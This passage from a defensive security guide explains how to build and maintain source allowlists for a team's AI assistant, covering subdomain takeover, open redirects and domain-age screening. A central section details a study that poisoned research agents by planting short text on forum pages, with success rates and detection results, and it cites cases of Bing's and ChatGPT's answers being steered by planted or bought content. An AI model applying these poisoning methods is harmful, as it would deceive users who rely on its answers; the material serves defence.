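It is unclear how far AI search products use these ratings. NewsGuard's *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) describes a partnership that let Copilot use NewsGuard's ratings to inform answers. But The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* reports that Microsoft publicly distanced itself from NewsGuard in February 2025, after Senator Ted Cruz demanded an explanation, and later removed references to the company from its website. The Daily Wire is a conservative outlet that is hostile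 to NewsGuard.

The Journalism Trust Initiative lists Microsoft's search engine Bing among the services that have built its standard into their algorithms. In a March 2026 report on Bing, Microsoft (2026) confirms that fact checkers, news publishers and research organisations supply it with "trustworthiness indicators", and that the same ranking applies to Bing's generative AI features. This supports the general claim that Bing uses outside assessments of trustworthiness, but not that it uses any particular rating. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension can show its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The extension informs the reader but does not change which sources the chatbot picks.

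A security team would gain little from either scheme. A careful newspaper can still repeat a vendor's mistake about which version fixes a flaw, and a specialist's blog may have no rating. On a help page for an education tool that used NewsGuard, Microsoft warned that many sites would come up as "Unknown". The tool marked unrated `.gov` and `.edu` sites as likely reliable because of their suffix. The Bing report has a more useful idea, that a first-hand account on a personal blog could have more authority than unsourced content. For example, an independent researcher who has analyzed a piece of malware may be the only person who can describe it.

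### An example list

One example is a German machine manufacturer with 800 employees and a plant in Japan. It uses Windows laptops, Red Hat servers, Cisco network equipment, Siemens controllers and some in-house tools written in Python. Its list has 15 entries, few enough for any of the allowlists compared earlier. The team should confirm each address before using it, since publishers move their pages.

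| Publisher | Address | Claims it may support | Needs another source for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Security Response Center | `msrc.microsoft.com` | Affected and fixed versions of Microsoft products | Severity |
| Red Hat | `security.access.redhat.com` | Affected and fixed versions of Red Hat products | Severity |
| Cisco | `sec.cloudapps.cisco.com` | Affected and fixed versions of Cisco products | Severity |
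| Siemens ProductCERT | `cert-portal.siemens.com` | Affected and fixed versions of Siemens products, and workarounds | Severity |
| Python Software Foundation | `www.python.org` | Which Python release fixes a flaw | Flaws in add-on packages by other authors |
| CERT@VDE | `certvde.com` | Flaws in the products of its industrial partners | Makers that are not partners |
| CVE Program | `www.cve.org` | What a CVE number refers to, and whether anyone disputes it | Whether the flaw really exists |
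| National Vulnerability Database | `nvd.nist.gov` | An independent severity score, where NIST has added one | Flaws that NIST has not analysed |
| CISA | `www.cisa.gov` | That attackers have exploited a flaw; flaws in industrial equipment | That nobody is exploiting a flaw |
| CERT-Bund | `wid.cert-bund.de` | Current warnings for organisations in Germany | Details of a fix |
| JPCERT/CC, a Japanese response team | `www.jpcert.or.jp` | Attacks on organisations in Japan | Attacks elsewhere |
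| Microsoft's security blog | `www.microsoft.com/en-us/security/blog` | Attacks and methods that Microsoft observed | How well Microsoft's products stop them |
| Google Threat Intelligence | `cloud.google.com/blog/topics/threat-intelligence` | Attacks and methods that Google observed | Which government is behind an attack |
| ESET, a Slovak security company | `www.welivesecurity.com` | Behaviour of malware that ESET analysed | How common the malware is among other companies' customers |
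| An independent researcher | `blog.researcher.example` | Technical findings that others can check | Any verdict that closes an alert |

Microsoft is listed twice, once for its knowledge of its own patches and once for its research on attackers. CERT@VDE, a response team for industrial companies, is included because a small machine maker may not host its own advisories. CERT@VDE's *Why CSAF?* says the team runs trusted-provider sites for its partners as well as itself. CISA also issues its advisories on industrial control systems and medical devices in CSAF format, according to an announcement republished by CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre. The team maintaining the list could therefore use the same software to add both CERT@VDE's and CISA's advisories to a private index.

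The Python entry begins with `www` because some products apply an entry to all its subdomains, and on those products plain `python.org` would also allow the project's public discussion forum.

A domain filter cannot apply the last two columns. Once `sec.cloudapps.cisco.com` is on the allowlist, the assistant can cite Cisco for any claim, including that a flaw in Cisco's own product is minor. The team can put the columns into the assistant's instructions and have software check the most important claims in its answers. For example, the software can hold back an answer that names a fixed version without citing the product's maker.

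### Admitting an independent researcher

A blog has no outside body to vouch for it, so the team has to look at its record. A sensible test would require all of the following:

- The posts contain evidence that others can check, such as file hashes, code or network captures, and the evidence supports the conclusion.
- The author has used the same domain for several years, and somebody independent, such as a conference or a vendor's acknowledgements page, links the author to it.
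- Of ten older posts that a vendor or agency later wrote about, nearly all held up, and the author corrected the rest in public.
- Nobody else can add text to the page.
- The blog answers questions that the other entries do not, or answers them sooner.

ExampleSec fails this test at once, because it has no older posts and no one else has heard of it.

Passing the test is only moderate evidence of accuracy. A blog that gets a quarter of its findings wrong would still produce ten correct posts in a row about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). An attacker might also buy or take over a respected blog. For both reasons, a finding that appears only on the blog should be enough to open an investigation but not to close one.

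### Upkeep

Mergers are a common reason entries go out of date. Google bought the security company Mandiant in 2022, and Mandiant's research now appears on a Google Cloud blog. A team that had listed only `mandiant.com` would have missed the new reports. The gap can be hard to notice, because an assistant that checks redirects against the list won't follow the old address to an unlisted one and will find nothing.

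Official directories give some warning of such changes. Under the CVE Program's rules, the body that supervises a CNA should review the CNA's scope after a merger, and the published scope should mention former names where that helps. CSAF publishers can announce the location of their advisories in `security.txt`, a standard file on a company's website. An earlier draft of the CSAF standard, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), allows several locations in that file after a merger but advises publishers to remove the extra ones as soon as possible. The team should keep an old domain on its list only while the new owner still controls it.

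If a publisher lets a domain lapse, whoever registers it next inherits its place on the allowlist. The risk is smaller for `.gov` names, which only eligible organisations can hold and which they renew every year. For commercial domains and personal blogs, a script can check each month that the site still responds, does not redirect elsewhere, and has published something recently. A site that fails should come off the list until the list's owner has looked at it.

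Pages on a healthy site also go out of date. CISA's *Leveraging the .gov Top-Level Domain*, a leaflet from an earlier registration system, gives the price of a `.gov` domain as $400 a year, but CISA now provides the domains free. The CVE Program's website holds an old version of its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* alongside the version that took effect on 25 August 2026. A domain list treats old and new pages alike, so the assistant should give the date of each page it cites, or state that the page has none.

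Publishers also withdraw what they have written. In the CVE Program, a CNA can reject a record it has already published, for example because the flaw turned out not to exist, but it must explain why. If someone contests a record, the CNA can mark it "disputed", and program members must show that mark wherever they display the record. Other websites that copy CVE records don't have to show it, which is a good reason to list `www.cve.org` itself. CSAF has separate document types for withdrawn and superseded advisories. A withdrawn advisory must include the reasons for its withdrawal, and a superseded one must link to its replacement.

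Threat research has no equivalent system. A company that finds a mistake in a blog post may add a correction, rewrite the post or delete it. If the team keeps copies in a private index, it should compare them with the live pages at each review. It should also store the sources of each answer with the ticket, because otherwise it cannot find the alerts that somebody closed because of a report that has since been deleted.

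During an incident, the best information may be on an unlisted site, such as a new page where a vendor posts hourly updates. Attackers can exploit the hurry by planting a page that offers a fix. A workable rule lets the shift leader add one exact host for 72 hours if a second person confirms it, either through a link from a listed site or by calling the vendor on a known number. The entry then expires unless someone takes ownership of it and puts it through the normal procedure. If an organisation-wide list applies, an administrator who can change it has to be on call.

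A list also tends to favour large companies that write in English, partly because the people who compile it already read them. In the example, only CERT-Bund and JPCERT/CC publish mainly in another language. Large security companies see the attacks on their own customers, so the American blogs might report a campaign against small Japanese suppliers late or not at all. At each review, the team should sort the questions that the assistant could not answer by product and by country. If several concern the same Japanese pump maker, the team should probably add that maker's advisory page before another American security blog.

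## Closing gaps on trusted domains that outsiders can write to or take over

The manufacturer's list names publishers, but a domain filter checks only web addresses, so it also admits pages on those publishers' domains that someone else wrote. A company may run a customer forum on its own domain, rent part of its site to an advertiser, or forget a subdomain that a stranger later takes over.

### Pages that outsiders can write on

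A site's publicly writable pages, such as forum threads and wiki articles, often have recognizable web addresses, so a narrower allowlist entry can exclude them. The addresses below are placeholders.

| Where outsiders write | What a broad entry lets in | Narrower entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor forum on its own host | `vendor.example` can also admit `forum.vendor.example` | `docs.vendor.example` |
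| Vendor forum inside the main site | `www.vendor.example` admits `/community` | `www.vendor.example/advisories` |
| Code host | `codehost.example` admits every project | `codehost.example/vendor/tool` |
| Blog platform with authors in the path | `blogs.example` admits every author | `blogs.example/@researcher` |
| Blog platform with authors in the subdomain | `pages.example` can admit every author | `researcher.pages.example` |
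| Rented section of a news site | `www.news.example` admits `/deals` | `www.news.example/security` |

Where a product doesn't match paths, the team can put the pages it wants into a private index.

A rented section is a part of a site where another company publishes content, typically product reviews or discount codes, under the site's name and benefits from its search ranking. No public report seems to link a rented section to a poisoned AI answer, so forums and code hosts deserve attention first.

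Companies already plant text in forums for chatbots to find. In June 2026, 404 Media reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products had been covertly posting there to influence chatbots' answers.

### Thirteen words on a frequently retrieved page

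*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), from Cornell Tech, is the most detailed measurement of this kind of attack. It covers three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, finding Mexican food near Austin, and choosing antivirus software.

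Between 17% and 23% of the URLs that the agents retrieved were on eight publicly writable platforms, and more than half of those were on Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner. An attacker who adds text to such a page can therefore reach many users without knowing how they will phrase their questions.

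The researchers simulated the attack without posting anything online. For each agent and topic, they picked the publicly writable page that the agent had retrieved most often. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever that page appeared, added about 13 words to its snippet. One addition was the false claim that many customers used CancelEase, a made-up service, to cancel Xfinity. STORM's report then mentioned CancelEase as a way to make cancelling easier.

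| Agent | Runs that retrieved the added text | Of those runs, share whose report mentioned the invented item | Share of all runs whose report mentioned it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The probability that a report mentions the item is the probability that the agent retrieves the text, multiplied by the probability that the report mentions the item once the text is retrieved. For Co-STORM, that is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307. The last column is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which planted material produces the answer the attacker wanted. The abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the text, but in the results it is the share that mentioned the item in runs where the agent retrieved the text. Reports cited the text more often, in 60–100% of those runs.

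This test favours the attacker by assuming that the search snippet shows the planted text. A search engine chooses about 25 words of a page for the snippet, and it might never choose a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. In a second test, the researchers avoided this problem by adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, using the three most frequently retrieved pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet when an agent retrieved the planted text, 30–53% of the reports mentioned the item. Over all runs, the attack success rate was 18–31%.

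Neither test includes the time a search engine takes to index a new comment, or the chance that a moderator deletes it first. The agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and current models may be easier or harder to mislead.

Results varied by topic. Some niche topics had few or no publicly writable pages that came up repeatedly, so the agents almost never retrieved the added text. When the agents did retrieve it, an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of reports, and an invented roadside assistance firm in 45–100%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were more sceptical of an unknown currency. After the news from r/biohackers, they ran 460 questions about poorly tested supplements and drugs through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

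### Blocking the platforms and detecting planted text

The simplest defence is to block the platforms. Zhang and colleagues removed Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora from Co-STORM's search results and reran all 176 questions. Pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and citations in the final report fell from 14.9 to 12.9. Co-STORM did not search more to make up the difference. The average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 5.

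According to the abstract, blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", which sounds worse than a loss of 0.04 points. A second language model gave the scores, and the researchers think these mostly reflect how well the first model writes, whatever its sources. The variety of sources also fell slightly, but the researchers note that their measure of variety may miss what makes forum posts distinctive, such as informal first-hand accounts. The effect could also differ for OmniThink, which retrieves fewer pages to begin with.

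A more basic problem for security work is that the score combines coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, so a well-written report with a wrong fact could still score well. The test provides good evidence that Co-STORM can write a decent-looking report without these platforms, but almost no evidence about whether its answers stay correct.

The eight-platform blocklist also missed many publicly writable pages. The study's sample reports cite one of them, `forums.xfinity.com`, a customer forum on the vendor's domain. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, was not on the list either.

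Automatic detection of the planted text did poorly. The researchers tried three measures of how predictable a text is to a language model, since some older attacks used garbled text that stands out. They compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 clean ones, and the measures scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The planted text was also more fluent than the clean text, so a filter that discarded odd-looking text would have removed genuine posts first.

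A language model could also inspect snippets. Checking only those from the eight platforms would add 7–11% more model calls, and checking every result would add 33–61%. The researchers estimated these increases but did not measure how much planted text the inspection would catch.

They also checked whether a poisoned report looks unusual. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, poisoned reports scored 0.86–0.89 against the clean report for the same question, while clean reports for different questions on one topic scored 0.72–0.80 against each other. The higher scores are partly expected, because two answers to the same question should resemble each other, so a fairer baseline would compare two clean reports for the same question. Still, the attack usually changes only a sentence or two, and a reader without a clean report has little to compare the poisoned one with.

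### Citation counts for OpenAI and Gemini

The researchers could not test the attack on commercial products without publishing false text on the live web, so they counted how often the products' reports cited the eight platforms. The platforms received 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 3 of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI Deep Research's.

The products do not reveal which pages they retrieved, and a model can use a page without citing it, so the citation figures do not show that OpenAI's product is 30 times safer. OpenAI may keep these platforms out of its searches, discard their pages after reading them, or cite them less often. Only keeping them out of searches would prevent a planted comment from reaching the model. The count also treats a vendor's forum or a GitHub page as an ordinary source, so the true share of publicly writable pages could be higher for both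 products.

### Security questions and code hosts

The antivirus questions are the closest in the study to security work. When the agent retrieved the added text, the invented product appeared in 60% of STORM's reports, 50% of Co-STORM's and 20% of OmniThink's. But the topic had only 11 questions, and choosing a product is more like shopping than investigating an alert.

The attack needs an existing page that searches return repeatedly. Questions about setting up common equipment probably meet this condition, because they tend to lead to the same few forum threads. But no such page exists for `updates-winsecure[.]com`, so the study's retrieval rates are of little use for estimating how often a planted post about it would reach an assistant. Questions about a newly disclosed vulnerability may be the most exposed, because for the first day or two, one code repository or researcher's thread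 could come up however the question is worded.

Blocking could also do more harm in security than it did in the study. Many other pages cover brunch in Detroit, but the earliest evidence about an attack is often in a researcher's post or a file on a code host. For example, the network security company Infoblox uses GitHub to publish the malicious domains from one of its investigations. There appears to be no published count of how often such sources have the evidence first, so the small drop in Co-STORM's quality score is not good evidence that the loss would be small in security.

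Allowing all of GitHub is also risky. Huntress's *Malware, from the Outside!* describes a user who searched Bing in February 2026 for a Windows version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Bing's AI suggestion linked to a newly created GitHub project under an organisation called `openclaw-installer`. Most of the visible code was genuine code copied from a Cloudflare project, but the download installed password-stealing programs. GitHub removed the project within eight hours of Huntress's report, and a near copy appeared the next day. Huntress concludes that hosting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it into Bing's answer. One case cannot establish why Bing chose that page, but it shows that a widely used product recommended a stranger's project on a reputable domain.

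The fix is a path rule that names the organisation and the project. The team should copy the organisation's name from the vendor's own website, because `openclaw-installer` looks official enough to fool a hurried administrator.

Even a genuine project usually has pages that strangers can write to. The account behind the fake installer had earlier opened an issue, a public discussion thread, on the official OpenClaw project to promote another of the account's own projects. An entry such as `github.com/vendor/tool/blob/main` allows the files in the project's main branch but not the discussions. Including the branch name helps because GitHub can also display changes from a stranger's copy of a project under the original project's address.

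### Abandoned subdomains

Outsiders can also take over part of a trusted domain without an account on it. An organisation sets up a website with a cloud provider and points one of its subdomains there by adding a record to DNS, the internet's directory of names. Later it deletes the website but forgets to remove the record. Anyone who can claim the same cloud site or network address then controls what visitors to the subdomain see.

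This happened to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in February 2025. Portal and Burton of Infoblox found that `ahbazuretestapp[.]cdc[.]gov` still pointed to a Microsoft Azure site the agency had given up. A group they call Hazy Hawk had created an Azure site with the same name. Hundreds of the new site's pages soon appeared in search results, where the CDC's reputation raised their ranking.

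The group used dozens of other organisations in the same way, including Intel, the industrial equipment maker Rockwell Automation and ESET, one of the security companies on the manufacturer's list. The pages led to scams and malware. There is no sign that the group published false threat research, though it could have done so just as easily.

Some takeovers are cheap. Intruder's *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* (November 2026) describes how researchers at the security company repeatedly requested network addresses from Amazon's cloud until they received ones to which Treasury subdomains still pointed. They gained control of five subdomains, including `irssearch.treasury.gov`. Faisal's *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each* (2026) reports that a 48-hour sweep produced 28 takeovers. The owners have since fixed the Treasury records, but Amazon has no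 plans to close the loophole. AWS's *Threat tactic spotlight* says customers are responsible for securing their own configurations.

Forgotten records are common even on well-known sites. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) cites a scan of the million most popular domains that found about 10,000 subdomains with such records. An attacker could not claim all of them, because some cloud providers block takeovers even when the record remains.

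A team can avoid most of this risk by listing exact hosts. On products where an entry covers its subdomains, `treasury.gov` would have admitted all five hijacked names, and listing only the Treasury's main website would have excluded them. The manufacturer's list is safe from the ESET hijack because it includes `www.welivesecurity.com` but not `eset.com`.

Allowing only exact hosts also helps against domain shadowing, in which attackers get into an organisation's DNS settings and create their own subdomains. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (2026) describes attackers who did this to government and school domains to promote illegal gambling.

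A listed host can be abandoned and then taken over. An automatic monthly check may miss the takeover because the DNS record stays the same when a stranger claims the site behind it. Somebody has to look at the page, and even then a glance may not reveal the takeover. For example, Hazy Hawk put up a site about thermostats and smart home devices on a hijacked Honeywell subdomain.

Listing exact hosts offers no protection if an attacker controls the whole country ending. *Google Domains Impacted by Recent ccTLD Hijacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers hijacked `.gh`, `.sl` and `.as`, the endings for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and obtained security certificates for several Google domains. Checking for the correct name and a valid certificate would not have revealed the attack. Such hijacks are rare, and the practical response is to suspend every entry under the affected ending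 until its operator has regained control.

### Redirects

Phishers use open redirects, the links that an outsider can point at any address, because each one begins with a name that people and mail filters trust. The address below shows the pattern, with placeholders for both sites:

`www.agency.example/find?noSuchEntryRedirect=https://attacker.example`

*Threat Actors Exploit Government Website Vulnerabilities for Phishing Campaigns* (Gannon, 2025), a report from the email security company Cofense, describes two years of abuse of government domains from more than 20 countries. Almost 60% of the domains with abused redirects had `noSuchEntryRedirect` in the address, probably because they shared a flaw in Liferay, a website platform that many governments use. Emails with links to US government sites got past most of the major mail filters, including Microsoft's and Cisco's.

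Redirects remain common in phishing, so an assistant that opens links from suspicious emails will often encounter them. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) found redirects in about 21% of roughly 350 phishing emails from the first quarter of 2026, but warns that the sample is not representative.

The retrieval software should check every address in a redirect chain before requesting it. The team turns off automatic redirects, and the software compares each new target with the list of trusted domains and stops after about three redirects. If the software runs scripts, it must also check redirects that a page's code triggers.

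Checking each address in a redirect chain against the allowlist works properly only if the list names exact hosts. In January 2025, the threat actor Hazy Hawk used an open redirect on the University of Bristol's website to send people to `agri-offers[.]michelin[.]co[.]uk`, a subdomain it had hijacked from the tyre maker Michelin. An allowlist that included both organisations' domains and all their subdomains would have allowed every address up to and including the hijacked one.

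### Uploaded files and hacked pages

Some sites let visitors upload documents and publish them under the site's own address. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) traces fake support numbers, much like those in the Dark Sourcery campaign, to PDF files on such sites. Bullock's *SEO Poisoning* lists Pennsylvania's gaming control board and the University of Texas's intelligence studies site among the affected hosts. The attackers gave the PDFs titles worded as questions, such as how to speak to someone at a given company, and reposted the text on Goodreads and Pastebin. Gemini and Google presented one of the numbers as genuine.

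An allowlist entry for an exact host still lets in a false file uploaded to that host. A path rule blocks the file if the publisher keeps its advisories and uploads in different folders. If the publisher mixes them, the team can copy the advisories into a private index and leave the site off the allowlist.

No address rule works once an attacker can edit the publisher's own pages. The team then has to remove the host, tell its owner, and recheck any alert that somebody closed using information from the site since the attacker first got in. The host should stay off the list until the owner has explained how the attacker got in and closed the gap, because deleting a bad page doesn't always keep attackers from coming back. Gannon found that phishing pages were concentrated on a small number of government domains, some of which had hosted files for as many as nine campaigns.

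Allowing an entire web archive lets in copies of almost any site, including deleted posts like those from Dark Sourcery, because every archived page has the archive's domain no matter who wrote the original. A team that needs an old advisory should save that one document to its private index instead.

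## Screening unlisted sites by domain age and registration data

When no listed publisher covers a question, a team may let the assistant read unlisted sites. Software can first check the age and registration data of each site's domain and hold back pages that look risky. The providers' filters match only domain names, so the team has to run these checks on its own search server or in its own retrieval code.

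In the running example, the domain to screen is the one that hosts the ExampleSec post. An analyst will probably check the age of `updates-winsecure[.]com` anyway, but may not think to check the age of the site that presents it as legitimate.

### What a team can look up

Screening starts with registration data, the public record of when a domain was registered and which company, the registrar, sold it. Other records show when the domain first came into use and whether security companies have reported it.

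| Signal | How to get it | Common gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration date and registrar | A free query to RDAP or the older WHOIS, the public lookup services for domain names | Some country registries publish no date |
| Changes of ownership | Paid archives of past registration records | Privacy services hide the owner's name |
| First certificate, the file a site needs for encrypted connections | Public certificate logs, which anyone can search at crt.sh | The certificate may belong to an earlier owner |
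| First appearance in DNS traffic | Passive DNS databases, which store lookups recorded by sensors on many networks | The sensors can miss a site with few visitors |
| Reputation | VirusTotal, or a security vendor's risk score | A new or obscure site may have no reports |

Domain registration records often lack a creation date. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) found no usable creation date for about 10% of 1.52 million domains. *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, gives the example of Gabon's domain ending, `.ga`, whose records omitted creation dates in 2022. A rule that treats a missing date as a bad sign would penalise every site under such an ending, so the software should record "unknown" as a separate result.

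Owners' names are even harder to get. Since the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, many registrars have hidden them by default. *LOKI* (2025), which describes a detector for scam sites, lists a hidden owner among its warning signs, but independent researchers also have good reason to keep their home addresses out of a public record.

Ownership history can also be ambiguous. DomainTools (2025) advertises ownership-history lookups inside Microsoft's Security Copilot. In its example, a domain passes from "CyberCorp Inc." to "PrivacyGuard LLC". That could be a sale, or CyberCorp may have signed up for a privacy service.

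An old certificate doesn't prove that the present owner has held the domain for long. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) found more than 192,000 certificates that servers were still using months after the domain's registration had ended. About 7,300 of them remained in use after somebody registered the domain again.

A lookup on a hosted blog returns the age of the hosting platform, which reveals nothing about the author.

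### How often new domains are malicious

The highest and lowest published figures differ about twentyfold, largely because each study means something different by "new" and "malicious".

Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) covers all of the nearly 85 million domains created in 2025 under generic endings, such as `.com` or `.xyz`, rather than country endings. By mid-May 2026, 10% of them were on blocklists, and Interisle estimates that about 20% are actually malicious.

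Infoblox's *The Cybercrime Machine* (2026) rates nearly 25% of 120 million "newly observed" domains as high or critical risk. A newly observed domain is usually one that has just appeared in DNS traffic, so it may have been registered years ago. The web page for Infoblox's *2026 Threat Landscape Report* (2026) puts the number of malicious or suspicious domains at 27 million, or 22.5% of 120 million.

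In *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*, Liu, Li and Xu (2021) put the malicious share of newly registered domains at 1.27%, which is at the low end of estimates. Their employer, Palo Alto Networks, advised customers to block domains for the first 32 days after registration.

For comparison, *Not What It Used To Be* (Szurdi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) classified 343 million registered domains of all ages in September 2025. The malicious share was 3.8% under the oldest generic endings, 2.8% under country endings, and between 11.6% and 23.8% under newer generic endings. Dividing Interisle's 10% and 20% by 3.8% suggests that new domains are malicious roughly three to five times as often as domains in general. This estimate is rough because Interisle's figures also include the newer endings and the two studies define "malicious" differently. The malicious share varies about as much by ending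 as by age.

Some other figures on the age of malicious domains are partly circular, because age helps determine which domains are considered malicious. DNSFilter, a company that blocks harmful sites, reports on CircleID that new domains make up more than 65% of the threat domains on its network, but it treats "new domains" as a category of threat. *INFERMAL* (2025) cites registration one day earlier as a reason to suspect a domain whose name includes "chase".

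### What these figures show about false research

All of these figures concern malware, phishing, scams and similar abuse. A phishing domain loses most of its value once it is blocklisted, so criminals keep buying new ones. Blocklists rarely include a blog for being wrong about a domain, so someone publishing false research can use the same site for years. The link between a young domain and a dishonest page is therefore probably weaker for planted research, though no study appears to have measured it.

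The closest evidence concerns political disinformation. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on about 550 each of disinformation, genuine news and other sites, using 33 features of each site's domain, certificate and hosting. Genuine news sites were much more likely to have old registrations, but time since registration ranked only 21st among the features, while the length of the domain name ranked third.

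The classifier did well on the prepared data and badly on live data. The researchers manually checked 100 sites from Twitter that it had labelled as disinformation and found that about five were. They still thought it usable, because a person could discard the false alarms quickly. One likely cause of the drop is that disinformation sites made up a third of the training data but a tiny share of the links people post.

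### A worked example of a 90-day rule

Planted pages are presumably rare among the pages an assistant retrieves, so a rule based on domain age has the same problem. Suppose that:

- the assistant retrieves 1,000 pages, of which 10 are planted
- a rule flags every page on a domain less than 90 days old, which includes 7 of the 10 planted pages
- 2% of the 990 honest pages, or about 20, are also on domains that young

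These figures are assumed, not measured. The rule flags about 27 pages, of which 26% are planted (7 / (7 + 19.8)), and misses three planted pages. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Case | Planted pages flagged | Honest pages flagged | Planted share of flagged pages | Planted pages that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting assumptions | 7 | 20 | 26% | 3 |
| Attackers use older domains | 2 | 20 | 9% | 8 |
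| New incident: 10% of honest pages are on new domains | 7 | 99 | 7% | 3 |

If the team excludes every flagged page in the first case, it loses about 20 honest pages, and planted pages fall from 1% of what the assistant reads to 0.3%. That may be worthwhile if the information on those honest pages is available elsewhere. In the second case, the team loses just as many honest pages, but the planted share falls only to 0.8%.

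Catching 7 in 10 is optimistic even for malware. Mashood and Nabeel measured how old domains were when VirusTotal first recorded them. Among the 1.16 million domains that they attributed to attackers and could date, the median age was 60 days and the 90th percentile was 403 days, so between 50% and 90% were under 90 days old. That is between 38% and 69% of all 1.52 million malicious domains, which include hacked sites and those without a date.

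The researchers also classed nearly every domain aged three years or more as a hacked legitimate site. An old domain that an attacker had bought would be in that group too, so their age figures leave out the most patient attackers.

### Expired and aged domains

An attacker can defeat a 90-day rule by registering a domain and waiting. The group behind the SolarWinds attack registered one of its control domains in 2018 and left it nearly idle for two years. Liu and colleagues found that 3.8% of domains that had a sudden burst of traffic after months or years of quiet were malicious, three times the rate they gave for newly registered domains.

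Buying an old domain is quicker, and the buyer also gets its reputation. When an owner stops paying, the registry eventually deletes the name, and specialised buyers try to register it as soon as that happens. As Thottungal Valapu and colleagues explain, the new owner benefits from links and bookmarks that still point to the domain. A search engine may also keep ranking it well.

Buying an old domain to get content cited already works on at least one AI search product. When the marketing agency Digitaloft asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos, ChatGPT cited lists on domains that had once belonged to charities and a bag retailer. One had been the site of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018, and about 9,100 other domains still linked to it, including the BBC's and CNN's. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* notes that this was one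 person's testing rather than a comprehensive study. None of the examples involved security research, but a purchased domain could just as easily host a false malware report.

The age rule catches a purchased domain if the registry deleted the name before the sale, because the creation date resets and the domain looks new. If the owner sold it directly, or the registrar auctioned it before deletion, the old date usually remains and the rule can miss it.

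Comparing dates can reveal the first kind of sale. If a domain's first certificate or DNS traffic is older than its creation date, somebody has registered the name again. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) suggests a similar addition to a rule that blocks new domains. It cites a case in which criminals re-registered the domain of an analytics service that closed in 2014. Online shops were still loading code from that domain, and the criminals used it to steal card details from more than 40 of them.

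The comparison also works after the 90 days. Unit 42 describes a phishing domain that expired in 2021. The attacker registered it again in March 2022, but it had no traffic until September, 173 days later.

A direct sale leaves fewer traces. *DomainHarvester* (2024), a system for finding trustworthy sites that few people visit, rejects any domain that has recently changed servers, let a certificate expire, or shown the advertising page of a domain for sale. Those rules suit a project that can tolerate losing honest sites, but they would reject a researcher's blog that had just moved to a cheaper host. It is better to check an old copy of the site in a web archive, which is how Digitaloft identified the arts charity. A blog that covered gardening until last spring and now publishes malware analysis has probably changed hands.

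### Honest sites that are new

Even on Interisle's higher estimate, four out of five new domains are not malicious. Many of them are empty or for sale, but some are registered in response to a recent event. Suppose ransomware shuts down the manufacturer's Japanese pump supplier, including its website. The supplier sets up a new domain to tell customers which remote-access passwords to change. In the same week, a researcher who has just left a large security company publishes the first analysis of the malware on a new blog. A 90-day rule flags both sites when the team needs them most, as in the third row of the table.

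Other signals don't separate a supplier's emergency site from an attacker's. According to *MANTIS* (2025), benign domains take an average of 10 days after registration to first appear in passive DNS, while malicious ones take 2. A supplier in an emergency will start using its new domain at least as quickly as an attacker.

Outside confirmation works better. Calling the supplier on a known number is enough for a temporary allowlist entry under the emergency rule. The researcher's blog has no older posts to judge, so an analyst has to rely on links from former colleagues and the evidence in the post.

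### What a reputation score measures

Search engines seldom return sites with a bad reputation, at least for everyday questions. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (December 2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues sent about 56,000 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing, then looked up the returned domains on VirusTotal. At least two security vendors had flagged 439 of the 125,555 domains, or 0.35%.

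Flagged domains made up 0.23% to 0.34% of the domains each AI product cited, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing, so the AI products were neither clearly safer nor clearly worse than ordinary search. But 37% of all domains appeared only in the AI products' answers, and most of these products tended to cite less popular sites. A security team's assistant is therefore likely to find many publishers that nobody on the team knows.

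The queries came mostly from trending topics such as entertainment and sport, so the rates may not hold for questions about malware. The researchers also counted only the sources shown to the user, not every page a product read.

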